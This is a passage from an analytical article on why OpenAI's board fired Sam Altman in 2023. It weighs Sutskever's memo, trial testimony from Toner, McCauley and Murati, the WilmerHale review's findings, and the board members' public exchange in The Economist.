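Zvi suggests a possibility in between, that Altman tells people what will keep them happy and get them to do what he needs, and is "mostly indifferent" to whether it is true. On that view, Altman might have said McCauley held an opinion because it was useful to say so, without either believing she held it or deliberately lying. Zvi is a harsh critic of Altman and was generalising from the New Yorker profile, but his description would explain why Altman took a risk that a careful liar would have avoided.

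## How much did the episode count in the firing, and what did the WilmerHale review conclude?

Sutskever was thinking about removing Altman long before Toner's paper came out. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had considered it for at least a year before the board's vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). By Hagey's account, Sutskever approached Toner in late September 2023, about a month before Altman allegedly lied to other directors. So the McCauley statement cannot have started the move against Altman, though it may have sped it up or persuaded a director who was still unsure.

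### The Sutskever memo

After Sutskever told the independent directors his concerns, they asked him for evidence. In his deposition, Sutskever said he thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought firing Altman was the right response.

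He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he knew of them. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

Reuters reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering this evidence for the board. That probably conflates a year of private doubts with a much shorter period of writing. If Hagey's date is right, the independent directors must have asked for the memo only weeks before the firing.

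Sutskever said that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots used as evidence came from Murati. He also relied on her for a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, disputes the claim and says he only asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and OpenAI.

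Sutskever also did not speak to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose view of GPT-4 Turbo was allegedly misreported by Altman. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through safety review.

Murati has since confirmed some of the complaints under oath. In a recorded deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked whether Altman had been honest with her by autumn 2023, and after a long pause she said "not always," according to a reporter's post in Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). She agreed that he had undermined her and set other executives against one another. Business Insider's trial report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quotes her as worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and a completely different thing to another." She said her concern was the chaos this caused,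 not safety.

Murati had raised something similar with Altman a year before the firing. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints, dated 30 September 2022, that she apparently gave him. In it she asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because she did not want to hear about them from other people.

The charge on the memo's first page is about how Altman treated executives. The complaint about the McCauley statement is similar but concerns how he treated directors, and the independent directors could check it much more easily. They had to take Murati's screenshots largely on trust, and questioning Kwon or Lightcap would have risked alerting Altman. But McCauley could tell them herself what she had said about Toner.

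### Why Toner and McCauley voted to fire him

Toner gave the jury several reasons for her vote to fire Altman. In the passage that Slashdot reproduces, she first cited a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, then the concerns that two members of his management team had raised, and finally "his manipulation of board processes."

She did not say in that answer what the last phrase referred to, but it probably covers more than the McCauley statement. Altman's lobbying against her and his attempt to remove D'Angelo in April 2023 would both fit. So would a third episode, described in the deposition excerpts that Heath published. Toner testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's campaign for office while expecting Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after McCauley, D'Angelo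 and Toner told him it seemed very inappropriate.

McCauley told the jury, also by recorded deposition, that the board had "buckets of concerns," as Piedmont Exedra reported. These included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. They were also hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty.

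The McCauley statement was one of six incidents she confirmed in her deposition as reasons for the firing. The other five were Altman's delay in adding a safety expert to the board, his assurance that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, a test of GPT-4 in India without that board's review, the launch of ChatGPT without notice to the directors, and his claim about GPT-4 Turbo. Toner has also complained that Altman did not disclose that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund.

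The lawyer chose the incidents, and in Heath's excerpt nobody asked McCauley to rank them. She confirmed that the McCauley statement was one of the reasons for the firing, but did not say it was the main one.

Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview, quoted by Fortune, that the directors looked at the incidents together because Altman could always find "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for any one of them. On that view, how much the McCauley statement mattered depends on what it added to the directors' existing suspicions.

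The episode probably contributed a good deal to the firing. ChatGPT's launch was almost a year old by then, and the attempt to remove D'Angelo had failed. The McCauley statement was recent, and it concerned the membership of the only body that could fire Altman. It also gave the directors a reason to hurry, because they would need four votes on the six-member board, and Toner's was one of them.

Other evidence suggests that the executives' complaints mattered more. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, according to Field. She called the directors' conversations with Murati "a significant factor" in the decision. Sutskever had supported removing Toner at one point, so he is unlikely to have voted to fire Altman merely for attempting it. If he believed that Altman had lied to win his support, that would have been a different grievance,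 consistent with what his memo said about Altman's treatment of executives.

The episode was therefore most likely one of several reasons for the firing, and it strengthened a case the directors were already building. They might well have fired Altman without it, though perhaps not in November.

### What WilmerHale concluded

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the firing. The board then had three members: D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman; Bret Taylor, its chair; and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with executives and the old board's members and advisers.

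OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the firing. It also found that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The special committee then recommended that the board endorse his return, and the board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman. The published findings do not attribute that expression of confidence to WilmerHale.

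WilmerHale also listed matters that had not led to the firing, namely product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and statements to investors, customers or business partners. The list does not include statements to the board, which the old directors had complained about. In their announcement of 17 November, they accused Altman of a lack of candour with them, and WilmerHale concluded that the announcement accurately recounted their reasons. This conclusion supports the directors' sincerity but leaves open whether they were right about Altman.

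WilmerHale's finding on safety may be consistent with McCauley's testimony, even though four of the six incidents concerned safety expertise or safety reviews. The directors could object to what Altman told them about a review without believing that the product was dangerous, and WilmerHale may have counted such complaints as a matter of trust.

The lawyers criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. This criticism also applies to the McCauley statement, since neither Bloomberg nor The New York Times described anyone asking Altman about it before the firing. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

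Taylor was more generous to the old directors when he spoke to reporters that day. OODA Loop (2024) quotes him as saying the review concluded that they "acted in good faith," a phrase that isn't in OpenAI's published summary.

Press coverage tended to make the result sound like an acquittal. For example, Bloomberg Law ran the headline *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), although the article opens with the more careful statement that the inquiry cleared Altman of wrongdoing that would have mandated his firing.

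### Is there a written report?

OpenAI published a summary of the review that is a few paragraphs long and does not mention McCauley, the CSET paper or the attempt to remove Toner. Journalists at the time assumed that a longer document existed. OODA Loop, for instance, stated that the lawyers had submitted their report that day. *An OA update*, an online post about the end of the investigation, gave an 85 per cent chance that the full report would stay unpublished.

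WilmerHale's investigation did not produce a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the April 2026 New Yorker profile by Farrow and Marantz. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times on its progress and conclusions. If there was no written report, the "report" in the 2024 coverage was probably either those briefings or OpenAI's summary.

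Without a report, outsiders have to rely on the committee's account of what the lawyers told it, so the committee's independence matters. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make disinterested decisions about him. She recalled that Taylor raised the problem himself when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat, saying he had known Altman for a very long time. Taylor's disclosure suggests he was open about the conflict, but it does not remove it.

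D'Angelo's position counts somewhat in the review's favour. He had been on the old board, had voted to fire Altman and could easily have heard McCauley's side directly, yet Taylor described the decision to keep Altman as unanimous. D'Angelo may have come to doubt that Altman lied, or he may have thought the lie was not serious enough to justify another upheaval. He has not publicly said which of these is right.

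### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley answered in May 2024 with a guest essay in The Economist. They accused Altman of working against the board's oversight and wrote of "a toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI. They also argued that pressure for profit had made the company's self-regulation unenforceable and called for governments to regulate the industry, as TechSpot (2024) reported.

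Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that they pointed out that Toner and McCauley had taken part in the WilmerHale review, and that its results did not support replacing Altman on safety grounds. They also defended the launch of ChatGPT, writing that the underlying model had been available for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen how popular the chatbot would become.

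That is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that Altman hid a major decision from the board, but it does less to explain why he told the directors nothing at all. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified in 2026 that the entire board had raised concerns about the lack of communication.

Taylor and Summers also described Altman as forthcoming with them. This is weak evidence of how he treated the previous directors, because he had just been fired over a lack of candour and then reinstated, which gave him good reason to be careful with the new ones.

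Taylor responded separately to Toner's podcast interview. In the statement TechSpot printed, he said he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues." He repeated WilmerHale's list of matters that had not led to the firing, and added that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. He did not mention the accusation that Altman had misquoted McCauley.

The employees' support for Altman has little bearing on it either. Hardly any of them could have known what he told Sutskever in private, and some who wanted Altman back had serious complaints about him. Murati, the memo's main source, was the first to sign the employees' letter. She testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart," and Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought the company "would be destroyed."

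### Does the finding mean that Altman did not lie?

Some people have inferred from the words "did not mandate removal" that WilmerHale found no proof that Altman lied to the board. They argue that a board has to fire a chief executive who lies to directors to change its membership, so WilmerHale could not have found such a lie and still concluded that the board did not have to fire him.

The argument depends on what "mandate" means, and OpenAI did not explain the standard that WilmerHale applied. The premise is defensible as a view of what a good board should do, because directors cannot supervise someone who uses deception to choose his own supervisors. It is much more doubtful as a description of what directors must do. They could reprimand a chief executive who had lied to them, change how he reports to them, or remove him from the board but keep him in his job. WilmerHale found that firing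 Altman was allowed but not required, and that could be true even if he was proven to have lied.

The lawyers may also have been unable to establish what happened. Altman allegedly made the McCauley statement in a private conversation, and the 30,000 documents may contain no record of it. If the people involved gave conflicting accounts, WilmerHale could have described a loss of trust without deciding whom to believe.

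WilmerHale's finding is still some evidence that no clear proof turned up that Altman deliberately deceived Sutskever. OpenAI stated that the firm had examined the management and governance issues raised with the old board, and an alleged lie about a director's seat was surely one of them. If the lawyers had found such proof, the new board would have found it harder to declare full confidence in Altman. The finding is much weaker evidence about whether Altman misquoted McCauley, because he could have done so by mistake, by exaggeration or on purpose without contradicting anything WilmerHale is known to have found.
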